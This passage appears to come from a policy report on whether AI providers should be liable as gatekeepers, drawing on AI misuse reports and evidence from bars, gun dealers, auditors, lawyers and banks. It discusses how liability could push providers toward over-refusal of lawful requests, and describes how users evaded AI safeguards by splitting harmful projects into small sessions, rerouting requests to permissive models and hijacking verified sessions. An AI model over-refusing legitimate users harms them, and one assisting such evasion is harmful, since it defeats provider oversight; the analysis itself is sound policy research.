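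Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that unclear liability rules could make models overly cautious about complex or sensitive subjects. The extent would depend on the filter's accuracy. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests for investment letters, 100 of them from swindlers. A filter catches 90 of the swindlers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest users, or 9,999 people. With the illustrative figures used earlier, where a letter is worth $1 and a fraud costs $10,000, refusing every flagged request would lose about $10,000 in benefits and prevent $900,000 of harm. The refusals would therefore do more good than harm, even though the filter flags 111 honest users for every swindler. But if each lawful request were worth $200, as some scientific work might be, the same filter would lose about $2 million in benefits, more than the harm it prevented.

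The provider also has to decide whether to answer the requests that pass the filter. About 1 in 99,000 of these would be fraudulent. A provider that owed full damages and couldn't raise its price would refuse only if the rate reached 1 in 50,000, so it would keep writing the letters. If the filter caught only half of the swindlers, about 1 in 20,000 of the remaining requests would be fraudulent, and the provider would do better to stop writing investment letters for anyone. The letters would still benefit society, because their expected harm doesn't outweigh their value until the rate reaches 1 in 10,000. In this example, full liability is tolerable only if the filter catches at least four swindlers in five.

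### Requests that are hard to judge

Some requests are equally useful for good and bad purposes. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a program for improving the molecules in them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue included molecules that paralyse. Anthropic's biological filter let the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that in such technical fields a filter alone can't allow beneficial work while blocking harmful work.

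Even users may not know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If an AI provider had asked one of them about his intentions, he could have given an honest but misleading answer.

Users can also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but its safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over smaller, later sessions. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request looked routine, but together they showed that he was trying to get around European trade controls. Claude's instructions for the dating apps looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed that the company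 was telling its customers they were talking to real people.

To recognise such a project, a provider has to keep records and compare them. Some business customers buy access with "zero data retention", which means the provider does not keep their requests. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide what its customers were doing. Lawful businesses also want zero data retention, to protect their secrets, so its use is not suspicious in itself. But if a court treated it as a complete excuse, a provider could reduce its liability by choosing to know less, as some taxi firms reduce theirs by registering each cab as a separate company. Deployers make the problem harder, because the provider may know only the business that built the product, not the people who use it.

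### Does a refusal prevent the harm?

Users refused by one model can often turn to another. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life scientists' platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, then changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. In OpenAI's case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later uploaded progress reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, and described using locally run models, especially Chinese ones, in similar work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that such users increasingly combined several models.

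Providers also can't control software that a user has already built. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to develop a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further development but not the surveillance.

Other evidence suggests that substitutes are often worse. Most attackers can't build their own models and rely on established services such as Gemini, according to Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI*. Its example is Xanthorox, which was sold as a custom AI for crime but combined commercial and open-source tools. Criminals also steal and trade access to commercial models, which they would have little reason to do if free ones were just as good. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen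 ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all without success.

A refusal can be useful even if it only moves someone to a weaker model. Anthropic's filters left a researcher who was planning risky bird flu experiments with only two older models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimated that these gave mostly clerical help, and much less help than its best models could have given.

This advantage is temporary, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest commercial ones. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could help them keep up. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, many of which anyone can download. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers had little to do with those subjects, and it did not inherit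 Claude's safeguards.

The delay hardly matters for fraud, because the models that swindlers could download and save two years ago are already good enough. Heiding and Lermen's tests included models from Meta and DeepSeek that people could already download in 2025. In their trial with older volunteers, emails written by Meta's assistant drew eight of the twelve clicks, though the trial was not designed to compare models.

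### Checking the customer instead of the request

A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme can make similar requests, so providers have begun to offer their strongest abilities only to customers they have checked. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Engadget reported that the company planned to offer Mythos 5 first to participants in its Project Glasswing and later to more customers through a trusted access programme. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend computer systems continue work that its safeguards might otherwise block.

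Such schemes could reduce both kinds of error. The provider can refuse more requests from strangers because it has another way to serve legitimate specialists. In its report, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Fable became available only in June, near the end of the reporting period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected.

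Identity checks have weaknesses. One criminal group in Anthropic's report tricked people into completing a real identity check on a copied website, then took over their verified sessions. Checks also can't show what a genuine laboratory will do with its results. They take time, which may deter small companies and independent researchers more than large institutions with staff to handle the application.

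### Which harms and which providers meet the conditions?

The case for gatekeeper liability is strongest for serious biological misuse and advanced hacking. The people responsible may be beyond the law's reach, the possible harm is very large, and the strongest models still offer help that is hard to get elsewhere. It is less clear that providers need the threat of liability to act, because the leading ones already refuse many requests in these fields. Liability would probably change a less careful competitor's behaviour more than Anthropic's.

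Providers can often detect influence campaigns early, but OpenAI found that the popularity of the accounts posting the material affected its reach more than the use of AI did. If so, refusing to produce the material prevents little harm.

The providers best placed to act as gatekeepers are companies that run a capable model on their own computers and keep some record of its use. The developer of an open-weight model acts as a gatekeeper only when it decides whether to publish the model and with what safeguards. A deployer may be better placed than either. For instance, a firm that sells a letter-writing tool to financial advisers could check their registrations at sign-up, which would cost it little and bother each adviser only once.

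The swindler in the pensioner example does not need such a tool. If he used a general assistant and the provider required proof that he was an adviser, a registration number would not be enough. The Cambodian network with the fake law firms used ChatGPT to produce false attorney registration records and a bar association card. The provider would therefore have to confirm that the account belonged to the adviser named. If the provider refused to help, he could download an older model and write the letters that evening. Making the provider pay for a single batch of letters would therefore prevent little fraud, unless many swindlers are too lazy or unskilled to switch models.

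Fraud is easier to detect and stop when a scammer keeps using the assistant after sending his first letters. A Cambodian dating-scam network asked ChatGPT to translate conversations with victims, keep track of staff, and prepare daily reports estimating how much money to take from each person at the end of the scam. Some of its members gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. Records like these give a provider much better evidence than a single letter would, and closing the account would disrupt a fraud that is still taking money from people.

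## Did liability make bars, gun dealers and employers prevent harm?

The economic case for gatekeeper liability assumes that gatekeepers who face damages will prevent some harm. Much of the evidence comes from American bars. A bartender can often see that a customer is too drunk to drive and can refuse him another drink.

### Bars and drunk drivers

"Dram shop" laws let a person hurt by a drunk driver sue both the driver and the bar that served him. In *Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability and the Reduction of Alcohol-Related Problems*, Holder, Wagenaar and colleagues (1990) explain that until the 1970s nearly all state courts treated the drinker as the only cause of a crash, even if the bar had served him illegally. States then changed their rules at different times, so researchers could compare states that had made bars liable with states that had not.

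The Community Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of public health experts, reviewed 11 studies of these laws in 2011. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Alcohol, Drugs and Tobacco* (2019) reports that six of them measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes and found a median fall of 6.4%. The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* lists the individual studies' estimates, which range from a 3.7% fall to an 11.3% fall. Crashes involving an impaired driver kill more than 10,000 Americans a year, so a 6.4% fall would save several hundred lives.

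The agreement among the 11 studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them used the same federal records of fatal crashes from overlapping periods between 1982 and 1995. Many states were also raising their drinking ages and toughening their drink-driving laws in those years. The researchers allowed for several of these changes, but states that make bars liable may also differ from other states in ways that are harder to measure.

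We also don't know what the bars did differently. Stout and colleagues, whose study is in the table, used health surveys from 1984 to 1995 and found that the odds of driving after drinking were about 4% lower in states with dram shop liability, but heavy drinking was no less common. Perhaps bars found other ways to get drunk customers home. Stout and colleagues also found more heavy drinking and more drunk driving where adult drinkers could sue the bar over their own injuries. If that link is causal, liability for harm to bystanders and liability for harm to users can have opposite effects.

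### The Texas lawsuits

Texas provides a better test because the change there was sudden. Texas bars had no history of liability until plaintiffs filed two major cases, in January 1983 and November 1984. Holder and colleagues studied monthly counts of single-vehicle nighttime crashes that caused injuries from 1978 to 1988. These crashes fell by 6.5% after the first case and by another 5.3% after the second, a total drop of between 11% and 12%. The estimates account for crash trends in the rest of the country and for new Texas laws on drink-driving, seat belts and the drinking age.

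The falls came when the plaintiffs filed their cases, three or four years before the appeal courts ruled on them. Texas newspapers published nothing about the liability of bars between 1978 and 1982, but they and the state's trade journal then covered the lawsuits. Bar owners seem to have reacted to the news that a victim could sue them, before any court had confirmed it.

If publicity was the whole cause, the effect should have faded as news coverage did. Holder and colleagues tested this and found that a sudden, permanent fall fitted the data best. But the Community Guide's entry for the journal article, *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries* (Wagenaar and Holder, 1991), describes a temporary first effect and a lasting one that developed gradually. Both accounts include a lasting effect, but they disagree about how much of the initial fall survived.

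The main weakness is that this evidence comes from one state, and nobody observed what its bars did. Holder and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis in North Carolina, where the courts also made bars liable in the early 1980s. They had to give up because a major drink-driving law took effect at almost the same time.

A trade magazine had surveyed bars and restaurants in other states. In states with high liability, 50% said they refused drinks to drunk customers more than once or twice a month, compared with 34% in states with low liability. Only 9% in high-liability states offered cheap-drink promotions such as happy hours, compared with 30% in low-liability states. But only 11.7% of the businesses replied, and owners who fear a lawsuit have a reason to say they refuse drunk customers.

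Training staff and checking identity documents were equally common in both groups. This matters because Holder and colleagues recommended rewarding bars for precautions, and training is the precaution that legislators can check most easily. Texas adopted such a rule in 1987, giving bars immunity if they sent their staff on approved courses, but a bar could do this and still serve drunk customers. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Insurers knew little about each bar's risk, and in some states careful bars subsidised dangerous ones through shared insurance pools.

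### Stings and lawsuits against gun dealers

Someone barred by law from owning a gun can send another person to buy it, which is called a "straw purchase". A shop that suspects one can refuse the sale. Refusals by a few shops could make a large difference. Daniel Webster, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, reported that about 1% of licensed dealers sold most of the guns recovered in crimes (Webster, 2003). In 2020, police in Pennsylvania recovered 130 guns that a single Philadelphia shop, Delia's, had sold less than a year earlier. That count comes from *Expert Report by Daniel W. Webster, ScD, MPH* (2025), which he wrote as a paid expert for the city in its lawsuit against the shop. Raw counts also make shops that sell more guns look worse.

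In the late 1990s Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, ran undercover stings against suspect dealers and sued them. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster and colleagues, 2006) counted the guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of sale, before and after the stings, in these cities and in comparison cities. A similar study covered Milwaukee, where one shop had sold more than half of the guns recovered that soon after sale.

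| City | What happened | Change in recently sold guns recovered from crime |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Stings, a lawsuit, and federal investigations and prosecutions | Immediate fall of 46% (95% confidence interval 31% to 59%) |
| Detroit | Stings and a lawsuit | Gradual fall |
| Gary | Stings and a lawsuit | No significant change |
| Milwaukee | The shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns | Fall of 44% |

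The supply of new guns did not change in the comparison cities when it fell in Chicago and Detroit, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation. But the studies did not measure shootings, and criminals who could no longer get a new gun may have bought an old one.

The three-city study can't separate the effects of the lawsuits and the stings, because the cities announced both together. Capital B reports that Gary based its lawsuit on the stings. In Chicago, according to Webster's 2003 summary, federal agents also investigated the dealers caught in the stings, and prosecutors charged several. A dealer who fears prison, or suspects a customer is a police officer, has reason to be careful even if nobody can sue him.

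The Milwaukee case suggests that a fall of this size doesn't require a lawsuit. The shop changed its policy on 10 May 1999, the day after the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* reported that a local store led the country in crime guns. Police then recovered 73% fewer recently sold guns from that shop. Since the shop had supplied a little over half of the city's total, its decline accounts for most of the 44% fall citywide. Criminals did not simply buy new guns elsewhere, at least in the period studied, because the total would then have fallen much less.

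Unlike bad publicity, a lawsuit can still lead to a settlement that requires specific precautions. In 2006 New York City sent investigators with hidden cameras to about 45 dealers in other states to attempt straw purchases. Most of the dealers refused, according to Fox News (2015). The city sued 27 dealers that year, and most settled. In the last settlement, approved by court order in *City of New York v. Bob Moates' Sport Shop, Inc* (Weinstein, 2008), a Virginia shop agreed to film every sale, check identity documents electronically, train its staff, and use software that flags a customer whose earlier purchase the police have traced. New York paid for the software and the video upgrade. The shop could still complete a flagged sale if the customer signed a declaration.

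Regulation can impose similar precautions without a lawsuit. Everytown Research's *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower* cites a 2009 study by Webster and two colleagues, which found that trafficking was lower by that amount in places with strong regulation and oversight of dealers than in places with less. Places that regulate dealers strictly probably differ in other ways too, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

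Recent cases show that a gatekeeper can also be judgment-proof. In May 2026 Philadelphia settled with the companies behind two gun shops, including Delia's. Neither company had any assets left, according to the City of Philadelphia (2026). The city says WRT Management, the company behind the other shop, had sold at least 79 guns to at least 11 straw purchasers in about two years. Smoking Gun's *Philadelphia Settles With Two Gun Shops as Third Files for Bankruptcy* reports that WRT gave the city its insurance rights, worth up to $11.9 million, and that its owner agreed to leave the gun business. The owner can therefore no longer sell to straw purchasers, but an insurer pays for the sales already made.

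### What happened after Congress shielded the gun industry?

Congress reacted to the city lawsuits in 2005. After lobbying by the industry, it passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The main exception is for companies that cause the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns (Feldman 2024). New York's lawsuits survived because straw sales break such laws. The Supreme Court read the exception more narrowly in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson.

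Laws that remove liability should be as informative as laws that add it. *The Impact of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (Gius, 2024) studies one such law, using background checks to estimate gun sales in all fifty states from 1999 to 2016. Gius attributes an extra 41 checks a year per 1,000 people to the act, compared with an average of 76 over the whole period. The increase was in handguns, with no significant change in rifles and shotguns. He suggests that more aggressive marketing or higher production may have caused it.

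The estimate is unreliable because the act took effect in every state at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. Gius says he adjusted for changes from year to year, but that should also remove the act's effect, along with the effects of other national events. Those events included President Obama's election in 2008, which an earlier study linked to a 25% rise in gun sales. One background check can also lead to several purchases or none.

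Even a reliable estimate of sales would not show whether dealers became less careful, because lower liability could increase sales just by making guns cheaper to supply. This is the reverse of the tax effect that Lichtman and Posner described. The campaign group Giffords makes a stronger claim in *How 20 Years of Gun Industry Immunity Has Made Gun Crime Worse* (2025), which puts the risk of being a gun homicide victim 35% above its level before the act. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and much else about American crime changed in those twenty years.

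Better evidence may come from comparing states, because only some have begun to allow lawsuits against gun companies again. The University of Texas School of Law's *Trigger Warnings* (2025) describes new state laws that treat harmful sales practices as a public nuisance, and compares them with the lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s. A federal appeals court has upheld New York's 2021 law. Everytown Law's *City of Rochester Sues Four Gun Manufacturers* (2026) reports that Rochester is using that law to sue companies that made more than 40% of the guns recovered from crimes there.

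### Employers and unauthorised workers

Kraakman's example of the employer has a less encouraging record. Since 1986 the Immigration Reform and Control Act has let the government penalise American employers who knowingly hire people without permission to work. Employers must inspect each new worker's documents but can accept any that reasonably appear genuine, so a worker with a good forgery can get a job and the employer has a defence. The government also seldom imposed the penalties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that immigration officials sent employers 417 notices of fines in 1999 but only three in 2004.

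The law had side effects even though enforcement was weak. In 1990 the same office surveyed employers and estimated that about 10% had begun to discriminate by national origin because of the law. About 5% had stopped hiring applicants whose foreign appearance or accent made them suspect that the person could not legally work. The 1986 act itself prohibited this kind of discrimination. The estimates rely on employers' own accounts. Some employers may have hidden discrimination, while others may have blamed the law for discrimination they would have practiced anyway.

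Hamdani's theory predicts this result. An employer with several suitable applicants loses almost nothing by mistakenly rejecting one, so even a small risk of a fine can outweigh that loss. AI providers could behave the same way. Several of the fraud networks that OpenAI caught were probably in Cambodia, and a liable provider might refuse all requests from there for investment letters. It would stop some swindlers and lose few customers, but honest Cambodian advisers would lose the service.

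### How similar is an AI provider's position?

Liability was more successful where sellers could see signs of trouble. A drunk customer slurs his words, and most of the dealers in New York's sting recognised a straw purchase. An employer looking at a forged document has much less evidence to judge by. The same is often true of an AI provider, because a swindler's request for letters to pensioners can look exactly like an honest adviser's.

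Records can partly replace a face-to-face meeting. UC Davis' *Predicting Crime Guns* describes a computer model that used California's records to score the risk of each gun sale in the state. Of the 47 test sales with the highest scores, 35 involved guns that police recovered within a year. An AI provider could look for similar patterns across an account, such as the daily reports on victims that one dating-scam network asked ChatGPT to write. But a threshold high enough to be right three times out of four flags very few sales. The buyer's age was also among the model's best predictors, so a dealer who relied on the model would refuse many young people with lawful reasons to buy.

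A bigger difference is how easily users can switch suppliers. A state's dram shop law covers every bar that a driver could walk to, and in Milwaukee other gun shops did not replace the lost sales. An AI user can switch to a competitor in minutes or download an open-weight model. Gun buyers now have a similar alternative in privately made firearms, which people assemble at home. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, a study of police data from 2010 to 2021, found that these made up a particularly high share of crime guns in San Francisco, where nobody may sell firearms. It suggests that differences in access to legal guns may explain why the share varies between cities. If so, gun-dealer liability may achieve less today than in the 1990s.

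Victims also need to know whom to sue. Police can use a gun's serial number to trace it to the shop that sold it, and witnesses can often say where a driver had been drinking. A fraudulent letter has no serial number, so the pensioners will probably never learn which assistant wrote it. A provider that expects few victims to trace their losses to it has little reason to fear damages, however large they are.

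## Did liability make auditors, lawyers and banks stop their clients' wrongdoing?

Auditors, lawyers and banks resemble AI providers more than bars or gun shops do. They sell skilled help, and they often learn from the work what the client is planning. Because the client pays them, they also have a reason to overlook what they learn.

### How a client's fees weaken its auditor

Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, but the company pays the auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the next year, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction after the firm had already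 collapsed.

The legal scholar John Coffee told Multinational Monitor (2002) that it was once irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that provided less than 1% of its revenue. Selling consulting services then made each client more valuable to its auditor. The Supreme Court's decision in Central Bank of Denver had also stopped investors from suing firms that only helped someone else commit securities fraud. But Coffee warned in *Understanding Enron* that a case as peculiar as Enron could not by itself prove that corporate governance had failed generally.

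The fees Enron paid Andersen were well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but they mattered much more to the Houston office and the partner in charge there. Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, lists this difference between a partner's interests and the firm's as one reason auditors may protect their reputation too little.

But dependence on fees doesn't always make auditors give in to clients. *Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited* reports that auditors were more likely to resign from a risky client if it was an important customer of the local office. Offices without good safeguards for their independence may prefer to resign.

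An AI provider may well depend on a deployer that sends it millions of requests, though not on a swindler who pays $20 a month. A salesperson whose bonus comes from that deployer has more to lose from a refusal than the company does.

### Fewer warnings after 1995

Auditors who seriously doubt that a company can survive another year are supposed to say so in their report. This "going-concern" warning can lower the company's share price and make borrowing harder, so managers try to avoid it.

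The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for American investors to bring class actions against auditors, and generally limited an auditor's damages to its share of the blame. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) summarises a study of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After the act, auditors were less likely to have warned investors in their last report before the bankruptcy. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) found the same among 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. Warnings fell most at the six biggest audit firms, which probably had the most to lose in court.

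Both studies control for each company's financial condition, but the act applied to the whole country at once. The late 1990s were also boom years, so auditors may have become more optimistic for reasons unrelated to the act. Comparing states is a better test because they differ on whether lenders and investors can sue an auditor for negligence.

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) examines two states that suddenly and sharply restricted these lawsuits, California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995. Auditors in both states then gave fewer going-concern warnings about struggling clients, compared with auditors elsewhere. This is good evidence that auditors respond to liability. But these warnings are about the risk of failure, and a company can fail without doing anything wrong.

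More warnings aren't always better, either, because an auditor can be wrong in two ways. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* sets out the choice as a formula. Let p be the chance that the client fails, F the auditor's loss from a false alarm, W its loss from a lawsuit if it misses a failure, and λ the chance of such a lawsuit. The auditor should warn when:

p > F / (λW + F)

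Suppose a false alarm costs an auditor $1 million in lost business, and a lawsuit would cost it $20 million. If the auditor has a 10% chance of being sued when a client fails without a warning, it warns when the client has more than a 33% chance of failing. If the chance of being sued rises to 50%, it warns when the chance of failure is above 9%. The auditor knows no more about its client than before, so it can catch more failures only by raising more false alarms.

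The study tested this by comparing federal court regions. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents tend to be more favourable to investors, so auditors have more to fear from lawsuits in regions with more of these judges. In those regions, smaller audit firms gave more warnings, including more false alarms, while the four largest firms behaved almost the same as elsewhere. Where judges were less favourable to investors, the largest firms gave more false alarms than smaller ones, but the two groups missed bankruptcies at about the same rate. Much of the additional caution therefore seems to have produced warnings that investors would have been better off without.

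### Did the accounts become more accurate?

Restatements, which correct accounts a company has already published, come closer to measuring wrongdoing. Many correct honest mistakes, but some reveal fraud.

*Third-party auditor liability and financial restatements* (Al-Hadi, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studied 34,409 annual observations of American companies from 2003 to 2018. Companies restated their accounts less often in states where outsiders could more easily sue the auditor. The pattern was stronger for companies whose auditors did not specialise in their industry, perhaps because specialists were already careful.

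Hyun Jong Park and colleagues reached a different result when they studied a rule, used in some states, that limits how far auditors sued by outsiders can blame the client's own carelessness. According to the Translational Research Center's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (2025), they compared states that adopted or rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015. When a state rejected it, which moved liability towards clients, restatements fell and clients paid higher audit fees, apparently for more thorough audits. When a state adopted it, which moved liability towards auditors, restatements did not change significantly.

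The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Al-Hadi and colleagues looked at who can sue an auditor, whereas Park and colleagues looked at how much of the blame the auditor can pass on once sued. Finding no significant change also doesn't prove that there was none. But Park's result supports Tuch's view that gatekeeper liability has to be compared with direct liability. Victims can find and collect from a listed company but not from the pensioners' swindler, so the result does little to weaken the case for suing the swindler's AI provider.

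All these results depend on whether restatements are a good measure of audit quality. Restatements can fall because accounts contain fewer errors or because auditors find fewer of them. An auditor that fears a lawsuit might also resist a restatement, since it would show investors that the earlier audit was wrong. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, compared the usual measures, including restatements and audit fees, with detailed allegations against auditors, because there was little evidence that these measures capture how well auditors do their work.

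Liability can also weaken through court decisions. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, found that from 1996 to 2016 shareholders sued auditors less often and courts dismissed more of the cases. Better auditing can't fully explain the drop in lawsuits, because shareholders became less likely to sue, especially after 2011, even when a company had to cut its reported net income by 10% or more.

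The Supreme Court's 2011 Janus decision limited when investors can sue people who help a company make false statements. Honigsberg and colleagues compared regions where the decision changed the law with regions where it changed little, and concluded that it significantly reduced auditors' legal exposure. They measured lawsuits and payments, so their results don't show whether fraud increased. The courts may now be moving the other way. Law360's *Justices' BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability* discusses the Supreme Court's refusal to hear an appeal by the audit firm BDO, whose client AmTrust had to correct five years of accounts in 2017.

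### What happens to the clients whom auditors drop?

An auditor can reduce its risk by checking a suspicious client more carefully or by dropping it. *Auditor resignations* (Shu, 2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal risk increased, and that the riskier of the dropped companies tended to hire small auditors. This is the substitution problem again, but a listed company still has to find an auditor, and investors can see the change. Nobody gets a similar signal when a swindler moves to another AI assistant. Shu also found that share prices fell when auditors resigned, and that the fall depended partly on the risk of litigation.

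After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted consulting for audit clients, raised penalties for fraud and created a new regulator for auditors. *Resignations by the big 4 and the market for audit services* (Rama and Read, 2006) found that the four largest firms resigned from more clients in 2003 than in 2001. The clients they dropped in 2003 were also financially healthier than those they dropped in 2001, which suggests the firms had become less willing to tolerate risk. Companies that moved to another large firm faced bigger fee increases than before, and those that moved to a smaller firm no longer got a discount.

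These effects fit Hamdani's theory, which predicts that liability will cause some acceptable clients to lose their auditor and others to pay more. But liability may not have been the main cause. Sarbanes-Oxley added a great deal of work to each audit, and the four firms had just taken over many of Andersen's clients. A firm with too few accountants would drop some clients even if nobody could sue it.

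Clients can also look for a more accommodating auditor before the current one resigns. The American Accounting Association describes a study which estimated that 57% of the companies in its sample had shopped for a favourable opinion. Only 16% of these companies received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the rest. If a company avoids a warning by switching auditors, the strict auditor loses the client and investors don't get the warning.

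### Is a good reputation enough?

Some scholars argued that auditors and other gatekeepers don't need the threat of liability to keep them honest, because investors won't trust an auditor who approves false accounts. In a 1990 case against Ernst & Young, Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that accountants would be irrational to join in a client's fraud, since their reputation for honesty was their greatest asset. On this view, an auditor with thousands of clients would never risk that reputation to keep one of them.

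Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, replied that a rational company may use up its reputation as it would any other asset. Suppose an auditor can earn $10 million by approving doubtful accounts, with a 5% chance of being caught and losing $100 million in future business. Its expected loss is only $5 million, so it approves them. If it would also owe $200 million in damages when caught, its expected loss rises to $15 million and it refuses. These hypothetical figures show why a valuable reputation may not be enough to deter wrongdoing when the chance of discovery is low.

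Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, adds that managers may prefer a superficial audit. Auditors then gain little by being thorough, and compete by cutting costs. There are also only four large audit firms, so a big company that is unhappy with its auditor has few alternatives, and a damaged reputation harms an auditor less. An international group of audit regulators found deficiencies in 40% of the audits its members inspected in 2017, down from 47% in 2014. That rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that reputation already makes auditors careful, although a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were false.

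Experience in the United States also casts some doubt on whether liability works. Coffee notes that American penalties and damages for financial scandals are often about ten times as large as British ones. In 2018, for example, a court ordered the audit firm PwC to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. Yet Coffee thinks the underlying problems are much the same in both countries. This suggests that large damages aren't sufficient, though it doesn't prove that liability fails, because other differences between the countries could hide an effect.

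A firm may also want different reputations with different people. Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* examines the outside lawyers and accountants who help companies follow the law and investigate their own misconduct. These advisers want prosecutors and investors to think they are diligent, but they want the managers who hire them to think they are lenient. The managers benefit from the reputation for diligence too, because a respected adviser's approval gives them an excuse if something goes wrong. An AI provider has a similar reason to look strict to regulators and helpful to users.

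Coffee and Partnoy both concluded that auditors should face capped strict liability. Partnoy would set the cap as a percentage of the client's liability, and Coffee as a multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently received from the client. Coffee's formula would hardly affect an AI provider whose user pays $20 a month, because ten times the annual subscription is $2,400. One pensioner in the earlier example lost more than four times that, and the swindler wrote to several hundred.

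### Lawyers who must report to the board

Section 307 of Sarbanes-Oxley gave lawyers a duty that goes further than refusing to help but doesn't extend to telling the authorities. It ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to write rules for lawyers who represent listed companies before it (Laby, 2022, *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?*). A lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation must report it within the company, usually to its chief lawyer first. If the company doesn't respond properly, the lawyer must go to the board of directors or one of its committees.

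The rules don't require the lawyer to tell the SEC, but they permit it in some cases, for instance to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial harm to investors. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly let a lawyer reveal confidential information to prevent a client's crime or fraud if the client is using the lawyer's services to commit it and the financial harm would be substantial. These exceptions are narrow because clients who fear disclosure may not ask for legal advice.

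Researchers know almost nothing about how often lawyers use either power. A report to a company's board normally stays confidential, so they can't count the frauds that such reports stopped. The SEC has seldom, if ever, punished a lawyer for failing to report, and its rules don't let investors sue over a breach. Because Section 307 created a duty with little liability attached, it is poor evidence for or against gatekeeper liability.

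Other lawsuits against these advisers are also rare. Eckstein and Shapira explain that a claimant generally has to show bad faith, which requires internal documents showing what the adviser knew at the time. Managers have these documents but don't want to expose their own conduct in court, and the shareholders who want to sue can't get them. Victims of an AI-assisted fraud would have the same difficulty if they had to prove what a provider knew, since the provider and the swindler would hold the records of the swindler's chats.

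Liability can even discourage professionals from looking for wrongdoing. Cunningham points out that auditors long resisted any duty to detect fraud, and that lawyers resisted a duty to investigate the facts behind a sale of shares. Anyone who shows they can do a task risks a lawsuit when they fail at it. An AI provider that builds a good fraud detector might worry that a court would expect it to catch every swindler. Cunningham suggests paying gatekeepers rewards for work that the threat of liability makes them avoid.

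### Banks and their millions of reports

Banks have far stronger duties to check their customers and report suspicious transactions, and the penalties for failing can be very large. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

These duties have certainly produced reports, but it is much less clear that they stop crime. FinCEN, the American agency that collects the reports, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2017 that investigators followed up only about a tenth of the reports that European banks and other businesses filed. A year earlier, it estimated that authorities in the EU confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits.

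The second estimate includes money that the police found without help from banks, and nobody knows the total profits of crime precisely. It also leaves out crimes that people didn't commit because the money would have been too hard to hide, and the number of reports doesn't measure those either. The duties may therefore do more good than the figure suggests.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained how heavy fines can make such reports less useful. In his model, banks report some transactions to a government agency, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not if it reports an innocent one. A larger fine therefore leads it to report transactions that it finds less suspicious.

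An illustrative example shows the effect. Suppose that a bank examines 1,000 unusual transactions:

- 20 have a 50% chance of being money laundering.
- 180 have a 5% chance.
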